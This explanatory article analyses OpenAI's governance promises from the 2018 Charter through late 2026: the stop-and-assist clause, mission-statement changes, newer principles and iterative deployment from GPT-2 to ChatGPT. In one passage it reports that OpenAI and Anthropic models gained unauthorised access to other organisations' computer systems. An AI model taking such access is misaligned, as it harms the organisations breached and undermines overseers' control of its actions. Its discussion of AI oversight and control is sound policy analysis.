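# OpenAI's published plans for AGI governance and iterative deployment

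## What are OpenAI's plans, and how should their promises be read?

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019. According to OpenAI's *About* page, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation now governs the for-profit OpenAI Group. Sam Altman is the chief executive and Jakub Pachocki the chief scientist. The company's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity.

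Since 2018, OpenAI and its leaders have published a series of statements on how to build and release AGI, who should oversee it and how people should share the proceeds. They call their release strategy iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger systems to the public so that the developer and society can learn from each one before the next arrives. On governance, they have proposed, at different times, an international inspection body, common safety standards and, most recently, limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. No single document contains the whole plan. The statements have different authors, some are firmer than others, and OpenAI has redefined some of its central terms, so readers can easily hold the company to something it never promised.

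### The terms

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because this definition compares AI with people at paid work, an observer could in principle check it occupation by occupation. But OpenAI did not specify whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, or how much physical labour counts. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", wording that also appears on its *About* page. This version doesn't include any specific task or test. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and Pachocki set themselves the goal of giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI", which also makes AGI something a person might own.

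The definition matters because some of the promises take effect only when AGI is near. The Charter's wording at least let people argue from evidence about whether a project was close, but under the 2023 wording, two honest observers could study the same system and disagree about whether it qualified. The difficulty grew in March 2025, when OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it now saw the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. If no particular moment marks the arrival of AGI, promises tied to that moment have no obvious date on which they take effect.

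In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, defined superintelligence as future AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, explained the difference to lay readers in its newsletter by describing AGI as competence across a wide range of mental tasks. Journalists tend to use a simpler definition of superintelligence. In *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*, Das (2025) writes that the term typically refers to machines more intelligent than the smartest humans. OpenAI's 2023 definition instead depends on AGI, which is itself loosely defined.

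Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and keep to human values. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, used a narrow version when they asked how to ensure that systems much smarter than humans "follow human intent". In the March 2025 paper, OpenAI used a broader definition, which counted as misaligned any AI behaviour out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. These can conflict, since a user may instruct a system to do something that other people's values forbid. A company that claimed to have solved alignment in the narrow sense would therefore be claiming much less than one that claimed to have solved it in the broad sense.

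Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It recurs in the plans because outsiders can measure it, unlike intelligence. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that an international authority might track compute to find projects that need inspection, and Leike and Sutskever announced that their team would receive a fixed share of it. OpenAI is a frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable models of its time. Its rivals include Anthropic and Google.

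Recursive self-improvement has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, AI helps develop more capable AI systems, which can then contribute to further advances, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) explained. In the strong sense, development is entirely automated, without human oversight. Pachocki called this "full recursive self-improvement" in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) and wrote that developers should obviously avoid it. OpenAI reports progress toward the weak form and, according to Help Net Security, says it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely.

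### Who is speaking

OpenAI's published Charter is unsigned and written as "we" throughout. The company presented it as the product of two years' work, with comments from many people inside and outside the organisation. This gives it more standing than an executive's essay. The mission has even more standing because it also appears in OpenAI's Articles of Incorporation, the legal document that sets out the organisation's purpose. Critics of the company's restructuring pointed this out in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* and argued that any wish to build AGI must therefore come second to the mission. The details of the later plans have no comparable backing.

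OpenAI published most of those later plans on its website, some under the names of executives. Altman (2026) signed *Our principles* alone, but he wrote as "we" and made commitments for the whole organisation, so it makes sense to read such a text as the company's own. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), which contains advice for governments and other labs, is also a company statement.

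In July 2024 Altman published an article in the *Washington Post* on the contest between democratic and authoritarian AI, which *Fortune* summarised in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024). He also published two essays on his own site about the world he expects AI to bring, *The Intelligence Age* in September 2024 and *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. The essays are good evidence of what he believes, but forecasts on a personal blog don't reliably show what OpenAI has committed to do.

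Pachocki's essay of 22 November 2026 shows how quickly a personal view can become the company's. The essay, which OpenAI published, is written in the first person singular and proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) identified Pachocki as the author and reported that Altman had endorsed the idea on X. Eight days after the essay, OpenAI adopted the measure in *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement that uses "we" for the company. Altman and Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, wrote that statement, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

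In order of date, the main texts are these:

| Date | Text | Who speaks | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Charter | OpenAI, unsigned | Principles for building AGI |
| February 2023 | *Planning for AGI and beyond* | OpenAI, as "we" | Gradual release and preparation for AGI |
| 22 May 2023 | *Governance of superintelligence* | OpenAI; Altman, Brockman and Sutskever sign | International oversight |
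| 5 July 2023 | *Introducing Superalignment* | OpenAI; Leike and Sutskever sign | A four-year research programme |
| July 2024 | *Washington Post* article | Altman, in a newspaper | Democratic leadership in AI |
| September 2024 and June 2025 | *The Intelligence Age*; *The Gentle Singularity* | Altman, on his own site | The future he expects |
| March 2025 | *How we think about safety and alignment* | OpenAI, unsigned | Safety as continuous learning |
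| 6 November 2025 | *AI progress and recommendations* | OpenAI | Forecasts and policy advice |
| 26 April 2026 | *Our principles* | Altman, on the company's site | Five operating principles |
| 8 June 2026 | *Built for broad benefit* | Altman and Pachocki, on the company's site | Three goals for the company's next phase |
| 22 November 2026 | *Perplexity and Intelligence* | Pachocki, on the company's site | A shared measure of progress |
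| 30 November 2026 | *People must remain in control of the future* | OpenAI; Altman and Brockman wrote it | Limits on superintelligence |

Two of the texts have almost the same title. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote as chair of the board about OpenAI's new corporate structure. The June 2026 plan is titled "Built to benefit everyone: our plan", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone*.

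### Commitment, intention, hope

The verbs in these texts differ in strength, and OpenAI often mixes them on one page.

A commitment is a promise in binding language. The best-known one is in the Charter, which says that if a rival project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". An intention states what the company plans or expects to do. On letting outsiders help set the bounds of AI use, *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that "in the shorter term we plan to run experiments for external input". A hope is weaker still and may bind nobody. The same text says that at some point "it may be important to get independent review" before a lab starts training a new system. If OpenAI never sought such a review, it would not have broken its word, though readers could ask why it raised the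 idea.

Statements in the plain future tense are harder to classify. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it would actively cooperate with other institutions, and this counts as a commitment because it introduced all of the Charter's principles with the words "we commit to". In February 2023 it wrote that it would say more about independent audits later that year. That statement has no such introduction, so it is an intention, but it has a deadline, and anyone could check in January 2024 whether the company had met it. It is harder to check whether OpenAI "actively cooperates". How firm a promise is and how easy it is to verify are separate matters, and OpenAI often uses its firmest language for the actions it describes most vaguely.

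In its statement of 30 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that if building superintelligence meant that people lost control of their future, it would prefer not to build it at all. It called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". "Commitment" is the strongest label available, but OpenAI was expressing a preference, and it attached no act, date or test to it. The safeguards and capability thresholds in the same statement are proposals for an industry standard, so they also depend on other companies. Much of OpenAI's writing about governance similarly recommends what governments or rival labs should do. These recommendations are not promises about OpenAI's own conduct, although its later conduct may show how seriously it meant them.

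Pledges that include numbers can also be ambiguous. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to work on superintelligence alignment over four years. Fortune (2024) spoke to a half-dozen people familiar with the alignment team's work. One said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the share, which might have meant 20% in each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth. All of them said the team never received anything close to it. The sources are anonymous, but the announcement itself is ambiguous because it contains no schedule.

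The strength of a promise can also change from one text to the next, even when the goal keeps the same name. In October 2025, OpenAI aimed to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote only of an "internal belief" that by that date AI systems might do a significant fraction of the research alongside people. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* described this as a retreat. OpenAI did retreat from full autonomy, but Altman and Pachocki still listed an automated AI researcher first among the company's goals, and in September 2026 Help Net Security reported that the company was still working toward the same date.

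### Five verdicts

Five words are enough to compare a promise with what OpenAI then did.

- Kept: OpenAI did what its words required, by the deadline if it had set one.
- Partly kept: it did some of what it had promised, or did it late, or only in some cases.
- Dropped: it gave the promise up, or let the deadline pass, and put nothing contrary in its place.
- Reversed: it did the opposite, or adopted a policy that rules the promise out.
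- Not yet testable: the condition has not arisen, the date lies ahead, or no public evidence yet settles the matter.

Suppose a lab promises to let outside auditors examine every new model. The lab has dropped that promise if the audits stop, and reversed it if the lab then campaigns against a law that would require them. The March 2028 research target can't be tested yet because the date has not arrived.

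OpenAI's promises should be judged by their original wording. In its 2018 Charter, for instance, OpenAI made a loose commitment to provide "public goods" that help society on the way to AGI. It wrote that these then included publishing most of its AI research, but added in the same sentence that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Later secrecy is therefore not necessarily a breach of the Charter.

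OpenAI's later accounts of its past are no substitute for the original wording of its promises. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, disputed the March 2025 paper's description of the 2019 launch of the language model GPT-2. When OpenAI's own account is the only evidence that it kept a promise, any judgment about whether it did is only as reliable as that account.

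Altman's fifth principle of April 2026, adaptability, complicates the scoring. He wrote that OpenAI must be ready to update its positions, which The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* described as explicitly reserving the right to change course. A company that learns something new may have good reason to abandon an old plan, but the plan still counts as dropped or reversed. Altman also promised that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change. Announcing a change openly counts only towards keeping that promise.

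## What did the 2018 Charter promise, and does it still hold?

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, before it had a for-profit arm. That month Jack Clark, its strategy and communications director, testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) describes the Charter as a document that "governs how we as an organization approach our mission and the broader community". Because OpenAI presented the Charter to lawmakers as a rule for its own conduct, readers can fairly hold the company to it.

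In the Charter, OpenAI said it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. Not For Private Gain's open letter quotes Brockman making the same point: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". The Charter's most unusual promise, to stop competing with a rival and help it instead, makes sense only if OpenAI can fulfill its mission without building AGI itself.

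### The four principles

Under "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI committed to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It said its primary fiduciary duty, the obligation to put another party's interests first, is to humanity. It also expected to need substantial resources, and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. OpenAI was assuming it could raise very large sums without letting its funders steer it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, OpenAI has since committed about $750 billion to computing capacity by 2030, and some of its investors have grown more worried about its finances.

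The "Long-term safety" principle, which includes the stop-and-assist clause, commits OpenAI to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to get other developers to adopt that research. OpenAI assumed that the greatest danger would come late, when several projects were close to building AGI and none wanted to lose time on precautions.

The assumption behind "technical leadership" matters most because it justifies OpenAI's building a technology that worries it. OpenAI wrote that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" and that policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. A reasonable argument for this is that a lab at the frontier can try out safety methods on the strongest systems and decide how to release at least one of them, while an advocacy group can only try to persuade the labs that do. But OpenAI offered no evidence for the claim in the Charter, and Clark's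 testimony to Congress contains some evidence against it. He said that when researchers exposed biases in AI systems, the operators had usually made substantive changes without the need for hard laws. A company gives up far less by correcting a biased product than by delaying AGI, so Clark's example weakens the assumption without refuting it.

Another problem is that any safety-minded group can reason the same way. If each one concludes that it must be at the frontier, together they produce the race that OpenAI said it feared. The stop-and-assist clause was OpenAI's answer to this problem. It specified when the company should give up the lead, which the argument for staying at the frontier does not do by itself.

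Under "cooperative orientation", OpenAI promised to cooperate actively with other research and policy institutions and to help create a global community that would work together on AGI's challenges. This promise is best judged as partly kept. OpenAI and Anthropic have at times run safety evaluations of each other's models before release, although Fortune (2026) questioned how much cooperation to expect from two fierce competitors whose leaders can't get along. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) described how the three companies shared information to catch Chinese competitors who were extracting results from their models. They did this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Sharing this information protects their own products and falls well short of creating a global community.

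### The stop-and-assist clause, phrase by phrase

The clause applies when a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do". OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger.

OpenAI did not say whose values a "value-aligned" project must share. The natural reading is the Charter's own, which include broad benefit and no undue concentration of power. Anyone applying the term would still have to decide whether to look at a rival's legal structure, its published aims or its conduct. Anthropic, for example, is hard to judge. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the company's founders would keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters after it listed its shares in November 2026, while an independent trust could appoint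 a majority of the directors. This arrangement might be seen as protection against commercial pressure or as a great deal of power in a few hands.

"Safety-conscious" is a lower standard than "safe", because a project can take risks seriously and still have accidents, as Anthropic has. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report on OpenAI's compliance with its restructuring agreements, noted that both companies' models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems, and called OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. If one such failure disqualified a project, OpenAI might have no project left to assist.

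The phrase "comes close to building AGI before we do" could mean that a rival comes close while OpenAI is still far away, or that a rival is on course to finish first while both are close. The clause's purpose favours the second reading, because that situation is the dangerous late race OpenAI described. Under either reading, someone must compare the two labs' progress, much of which they keep secret.

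OpenAI also softened the trigger by writing that a typical condition "might be" a better-than-even chance of success. Because this figure is only an example, OpenAI could stop competing with a rival that has a 40% chance, or argue that an unusual case calls for a threshold above 50%.

Case-by-case agreements need a willing partner, and OpenAI did not write what it would do if the rival declined its help, though it could still stop competing on its own. An agreement between the two companies could also create legal trouble. In September 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that four consumers had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaching the main US antitrust statute by agreeing to slow AI down. The plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that coordinating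 on pace would need an antitrust waiver. A contract under which one leading lab stops competing with another would give such plaintiffs a more definite target than public statements.

### A worked example

Anthropic can serve as an example of a rival. *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Amodei has called the present the most treacherous stretch of the journey. That phrase describes where AI development stands but gives no date or probability, so it can't satisfy a test that needs both. If Anthropic published a forecast in December 2026 that gave a 60% chance of AGI by December 2028, the trigger would appear to be met, because the window is two years and 60% is more than half.

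Someone must first check that Anthropic means the same thing by AGI. If its forecast concerned systems that can do most work at a computer, a judge would have to decide whether this amounts to "most economically valuable work". OpenAI has no panel to decide this for the Charter, though it once agreed to a comparable one in its partnership with Microsoft. That partnership long included a clause that would end some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology when AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording. A 2023 agreement reportedly tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits, and from October 2025 an independent panel of experts was to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. In April 2026 new terms made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of technological progress, which Willison took to mean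 that the clause no longer applied.

It is also unclear whose success the 60% describes. If Anthropic meant that some lab would build AGI by then, and put its own chance of being that lab at one half, its chance of building AGI first would be 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. That is below the trigger, unless "success" includes being the second lab to build it.

Someone must then decide whose estimate counts. A company raising money may gain from predicting early success, and its competitor may gain from doubting that prediction. If Anthropic put its own chance of success at 60% and OpenAI put it at 40%, both could apply the clause honestly and reach different answers.

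Finally, the judge must compare the rival's progress with OpenAI's. Altman said in an interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, as Not For Private Gain reported that September. If he is right, a rival that expects AGI in 2028 is behind, however confident it is. If OpenAI always believes it is ahead, it will never conclude that its promise applies.

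### Does OpenAI already owe Anthropic its help?

By late 2026 there was a serious argument that the Charter's commitment to stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI, and start assisting it, now applied. Altman's forecast implies that AGI is well within two years for OpenAI, and so perhaps for any lab at a similar level. Anthropic may be further ahead, since the Hindustan Times article describes OpenAI as having spent much of the year trying to catch up with it in coding and productivity tools. Anthropic also has a claim to be safety-conscious and independent-minded. It refused to give the US administration unfettered military access to its AI, and the government then labelled it a supply chain risk, according to Desmarais in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Yet OpenAI has kept competing. In April 2026 it told investors that its computing capacity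 gave it a key advantage over Anthropic, Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026).

The best reply is that a company can lead in sales without being closest to AGI. Customers may prefer Anthropic's coding tools for their price or convenience, while OpenAI may have the stronger research system or more compute. Altman's forecast was also about OpenAI's own system, so it is evidence that he expects OpenAI to reach AGI early, but it isn't evidence about whether Anthropic will get there sooner. Nobody has publicly shown that Anthropic has a better-than-even chance of building AGI before OpenAI.

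This reply rebuts the claim that OpenAI is already in breach, but it leaves OpenAI to judge its own promise using evidence that outsiders can't see. The clause can't yet be tested, partly because OpenAI has never specified the test. OpenAI could reduce this problem, without conceding anything to Anthropic, by explaining who would decide and on what evidence. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to do roughly this in its first annual report on progress toward the mission, by confirming that it still stands by the commitment and describing what it has done to prepare for it.

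### Publishing research and restating the mission

The Charter gave only safety and security, not competition, as reasons for OpenAI to publish less of its research. OpenAI's hesitation in 2019 to release GPT-2's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, was consistent with this, because the company was unsure how the release would affect society. Altman now calls that worry misplaced, but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment.

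By November 2026 OpenAI was openly weighing commercial considerations. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reported that OpenAI, in its statement on human control, promised to publish its progress on perplexity despite the competitive sensitivity. The promise is a move toward openness, but it also indicates that OpenAI now sees harm to its competitive position as a drawback of publishing. The Charter did not list such harm as a reason to withhold research. The Charter also predicted that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important, and a public measure of progress fits that prediction well.

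A similar shift appears in OpenAI's tax returns. American charities must describe their mission or main activities each year, and the tax authority can use the answer to judge whether a charity still deserves its exemption. Willison (2026) compared the filings for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. In the original text, OpenAI aimed to advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and to help the world build safe AI. It also wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

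In its filing for 2018, the year of the Charter, OpenAI cut the sentence about open sharing. For 2021, it changed its aim from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying safe AI itself. For 2022, it added the word "safely", so that its mission was to build AI "that safely benefits humanity". For 2024, it replaced almost everything with a single sentence saying that its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In doing so, it removed the word "safely" and the line about financial return.

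Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that "safely" had appeared in every earlier filing. But in her own list of the wordings, the word appears only for 2022 and 2023, although the older versions did refer to "safe" AI. The list also contains six versions, which makes five changes rather than the six in the title.

The 2024 mission statement dropped "safely", but its wording matches the mission in the 2018 Charter, where OpenAI addressed safety in the next sentence and in a separate principle. Gioino quoted OpenAI's explanation that the words had changed "to serve the same goal". She also quoted Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, who read the change as a sign that profits now ranked above safety. He made the more careful point that boards are harder to hold accountable for safety when their mission does not mention it. The shorter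 mission therefore makes the Charter more important, because it contains the safety commitments that the filing no longer includes.

### "Our principles" beside the Charter

Altman published *Our principles* on 26 April 2026. The two texts compare as follows.

| Subject | Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | AGI should benefit all of humanity; helping others to achieve this also counts | The same mission, with nothing about others achieving it |
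| Definition of AGI | Systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | None |
| Power | Avoid uses that unduly concentrate it | Resist its consolidation; make key decisions through democratic processes |
| Duty | Primary fiduciary duty to humanity; minimise conflicts of interest | No equivalent, though Altman invites scrutiny |
| Benefits | Use influence over deployment for the benefit of all | Put general AI in as many hands as possible; drive down the cost of infrastructure |
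| Safety | Do the research and spread its adoption | Continue alignment work; let society adapt to each level of capability |
| A rival close to AGI | Stop competing and start assisting | No equivalent; expect periods of collaboration |
| Technical leadership | OpenAI must be at the cutting edge | No such claim, but a defence of buying huge amounts of compute |
| Openness | Provide public goods, including research | Explain changes to operating principles |

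The newer text is stronger in places. Altman wrote that AI labs alone should not make the key decisions about AI, which goes beyond anything in the Charter. He also named specific dangers, such as models that make it easier to create a pathogen, and promised to err on the side of caution when uncertain.

OpenAI's thinking about power has also changed, though less obviously. In the Charter, OpenAI accepted that another organisation might be the right one to build AGI. Altman instead contrasts a few companies controlling superintelligence with decentralised power held by people, and his remedy is wide access. The Decoder observed that he did not offer a range of competing providers as an alternative. Under his approach, OpenAI could serve billions of people, remain the central supplier, and still describe the result as decentralised.

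Instead of promising to stop for a rival, Altman wrote that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure that serious alignment, safety or societal problems have been sufficiently solved "before proceeding further with our work". This is only an expectation, with no specified trigger, and OpenAI would remain a competitor throughout. Unlike the Charter, it could require OpenAI to hold back its own work even when no rival is ahead, but the company would decide when such a period had begun and when the problems were sufficiently solved.

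By 30 November 2026, OpenAI had a third approach to the race. According to the Free Press Journal, it proposed shared standards that would require every frontier lab to show sufficient safeguards before passing a capability threshold, so that cautious labs would not fall behind. Under this proposal, OpenAI and its competitors would all stay in the race under the same limits, whereas in 2018 OpenAI had offered to leave it for the sake of safety.

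### Is the Charter still in force?

The April 2026 text did not mention stepping aside for a safer project, and Desmarais reported on that basis that OpenAI would no longer do so. The omission is striking, but Altman did not write that the new principles replaced the Charter. The full Charter, including the step-aside clause, was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026. Not For Private Gain found it there again for its September report and added that OpenAI had given little public indication of how it now regarded the obligation.

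OpenAI also has an outside reason to keep the Charter. In October 2025 it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its corporate restructuring. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's for-profit company, a public benefit corporation (PBC), must publish the Charter, which the agreement describes as "the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". A lawyer in the Delaware office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

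The protection is weaker than this suggests. Not For Private Gain read the agreement as a renewed commitment to stop and assist, but concluded that the clause would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which does not include it. The California Attorney General also secured 21 days' notice of certain changes, including any change to the company's mission but not changes to the Charter.

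OpenAI therefore has two public sets of principles. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the five newer principles guide its work, but it has not explained which set prevails if they conflict. The stop-and-assist promise still stands in its original words. Altman has promised to be transparent about changes to OpenAI's operating principles, so the company would have to announce and explain any decision to withdraw the stop-and-assist promise.

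## Why does OpenAI release its systems step by step?

In April 2026, Altman called iterative deployment "one of the most important things we've figured out". OpenAI developed the strategy through decisions about particular models, starting in 2019, and published its main argument for it only in 2023.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says that people might use such systems to generate misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with faked or abusive content, and automate spam. OpenAI therefore published a much smaller version and withheld the full one.

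OpenAI didn't begin with a plan for stages. In February it called the decision an experiment, admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. In May it announced "staged release", which meant publishing a family of models gradually and studying the effects after each step. The largest public version had 117 million parameters in February, 345 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes the intervals as a way to give OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

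By November, researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72 for the previous version. OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to release the full model. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could train the model further to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

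That last finding is weak evidence. A developer can't watch what people do with a model once they have downloaded it, and OpenAI conceded that it couldn't know of every threat. Other groups had also released larger models since August, so holding GPT-2 back any longer would have done little to prevent misuse. Some critics had opposed the delay from the start. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* accepted that misuse was a fair concern but argued for publishing anyway. The staged release gave OpenAI practice, but there is no way to tell whether it prevented any harm.

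In June 2020 OpenAI changed its method and offered its next model, GPT-3, through an API, an interface that lets customers send text to a model running on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the API would bring in revenue, smaller organisations could use models too expensive for them to run, and OpenAI could respond to misuse. It started with a private beta, reviewed each application before it went live and could cut off any customer. A developer can do none of this after publishing a model's weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI, for example, began with hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

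When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it described the chatbot as the latest step in its "iterative deployment of increasingly safe and useful AI systems". OpenAI (2022) hoped users would report problems that it didn't yet know about. By then its strategy was quite different from the one it had used in 2019, when it released the already finished GPT-2 one size at a time and could not take any version back. With the API and ChatGPT, it released each new generation as it built it and could still change or withdraw it.

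### The argument of *Planning for AGI and beyond*

In February 2023 OpenAI set out the reasoning in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Its argument can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

1. A gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one.
2. Real use reveals what theory misses. Most expert predictions about AI have been wrong so far, so planning in a vacuum is very difficult.
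3. People and institutions need time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write regulation, and they should do so while the stakes are relatively low.
4. The safest future combines a short timeline, meaning that AGI arrives soon, with a slow takeoff, meaning that much stronger successors follow slowly. If AGI comes soon, less unused computing power will have piled up for those successors to exploit.
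5. Therefore OpenAI should deploy successively more powerful systems and learn from each.

The premises about gradual change, real use and adaptation support taking small steps, but they don't determine how quickly one step should follow another. Only the premise about unused compute is a reason to take those steps quickly.

OpenAI also wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift at some point, and that it would then "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". The harms it listed were empowering malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and accelerating an unsafe race. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had read a draft that promised only to change "our plans", and he told Altman that the passage was too vague. The published version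 specifies which plans would change, but not how much harm would trigger the change or who would judge it. The outside audits that OpenAI called important in the same text might have provided that judgment.

### Does gradual release make the transition gradual?

OpenAI controls only the timing of its releases, and Soares doubted that releasing systems gradually would smooth out the sharp changes he expected. If an AI system learns to improve itself, its abilities might jump in the months between two releases, however small the earlier steps were. OpenAI also expected that AGI able to accelerate its own progress would bring change quickly in the final stages. It suggested that developers might need to coordinate a slowdown, which gradual deployment doesn't provide. Earlier releases could still help, since a government that had already regulated weaker systems would have some experience when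 a jump came. In March 2025 OpenAI adopted the view that progress toward AGI is itself continuous, which would remove much of Soares's objection if true.

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) agreed that time to adapt is valuable but argued that OpenAI wasn't providing it. He wrote that a developer that wanted gradual adaptation would release one system, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned all they could, and then release the next. OpenAI instead released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and was preparing GPT-4 for release soon after. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partially adapted to any of them.

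Alexander's standard is too strict, because societies rarely finish adapting to one version of a technology before the next appears. But OpenAI set no standard, so it can describe any interval between releases as time to adapt. In 2026 Altman repeated that society must understand and integrate each level of capability, which "requires time", but again did not say how much.

Alexander also argued that releasing even safe chatbots can be harmful. If each release attracts money and talent to AI, dangerous systems will arrive sooner and alignment researchers will have less time to prepare. He cited the forecasting site Metaculus, whose estimate for the arrival of superintelligence had moved from about 2043 to 2031, although he thought the forecasters had probably overreacted.

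### Unused compute and the race

OpenAI answers that objection with its premise about unused compute, which implies that losing years now may gain more valuable time later. Suppose the first AGI needs all the compute its developer has, and a far more dangerous successor needs ten times as much. If the developer doubles its compute every year, it will need about 3.3 years to build up enough for the successor, and researchers can use those years to study the first system. But if the world delays AGI while it keeps building data centres, ten times the compute AGI needs may already exist when it arrives, and the successor could follow almost at once.

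The same arithmetic counts against building compute faster. If the developer triples its compute every year, the wait falls from 3.3 years to about 2.1. OpenAI has since been buying what Altman calls "huge amounts of compute", partly through its Stargate data-centre project, and he wants to drive the cost of AI infrastructure "way down". OpenAI could reply that the premise concerns idle compute and that its own chips are busy. That is true, but a company could move chips from serving customers to running a stronger system. Cheaper compute also makes the stronger system more affordable for everyone. The premise may well be true, but OpenAI can't comfortably use it to justify its own speed while working to end the compute scarcity that a slow takeoff depends on.

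OpenAI also thought that short timelines would make coordination easier. The launch of ChatGPT is the obvious test of this, and rivals responded by hurrying. According to *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, a second-hand summary of a press article, Altman pushed for the launch to beat competitors and to observe real use, although some staff doubted that the product was ready. The summary lists Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chatbot among the competing releases that followed. Bard is the better example of a rival because OpenAI helped Microsoft build the Bing chatbot.

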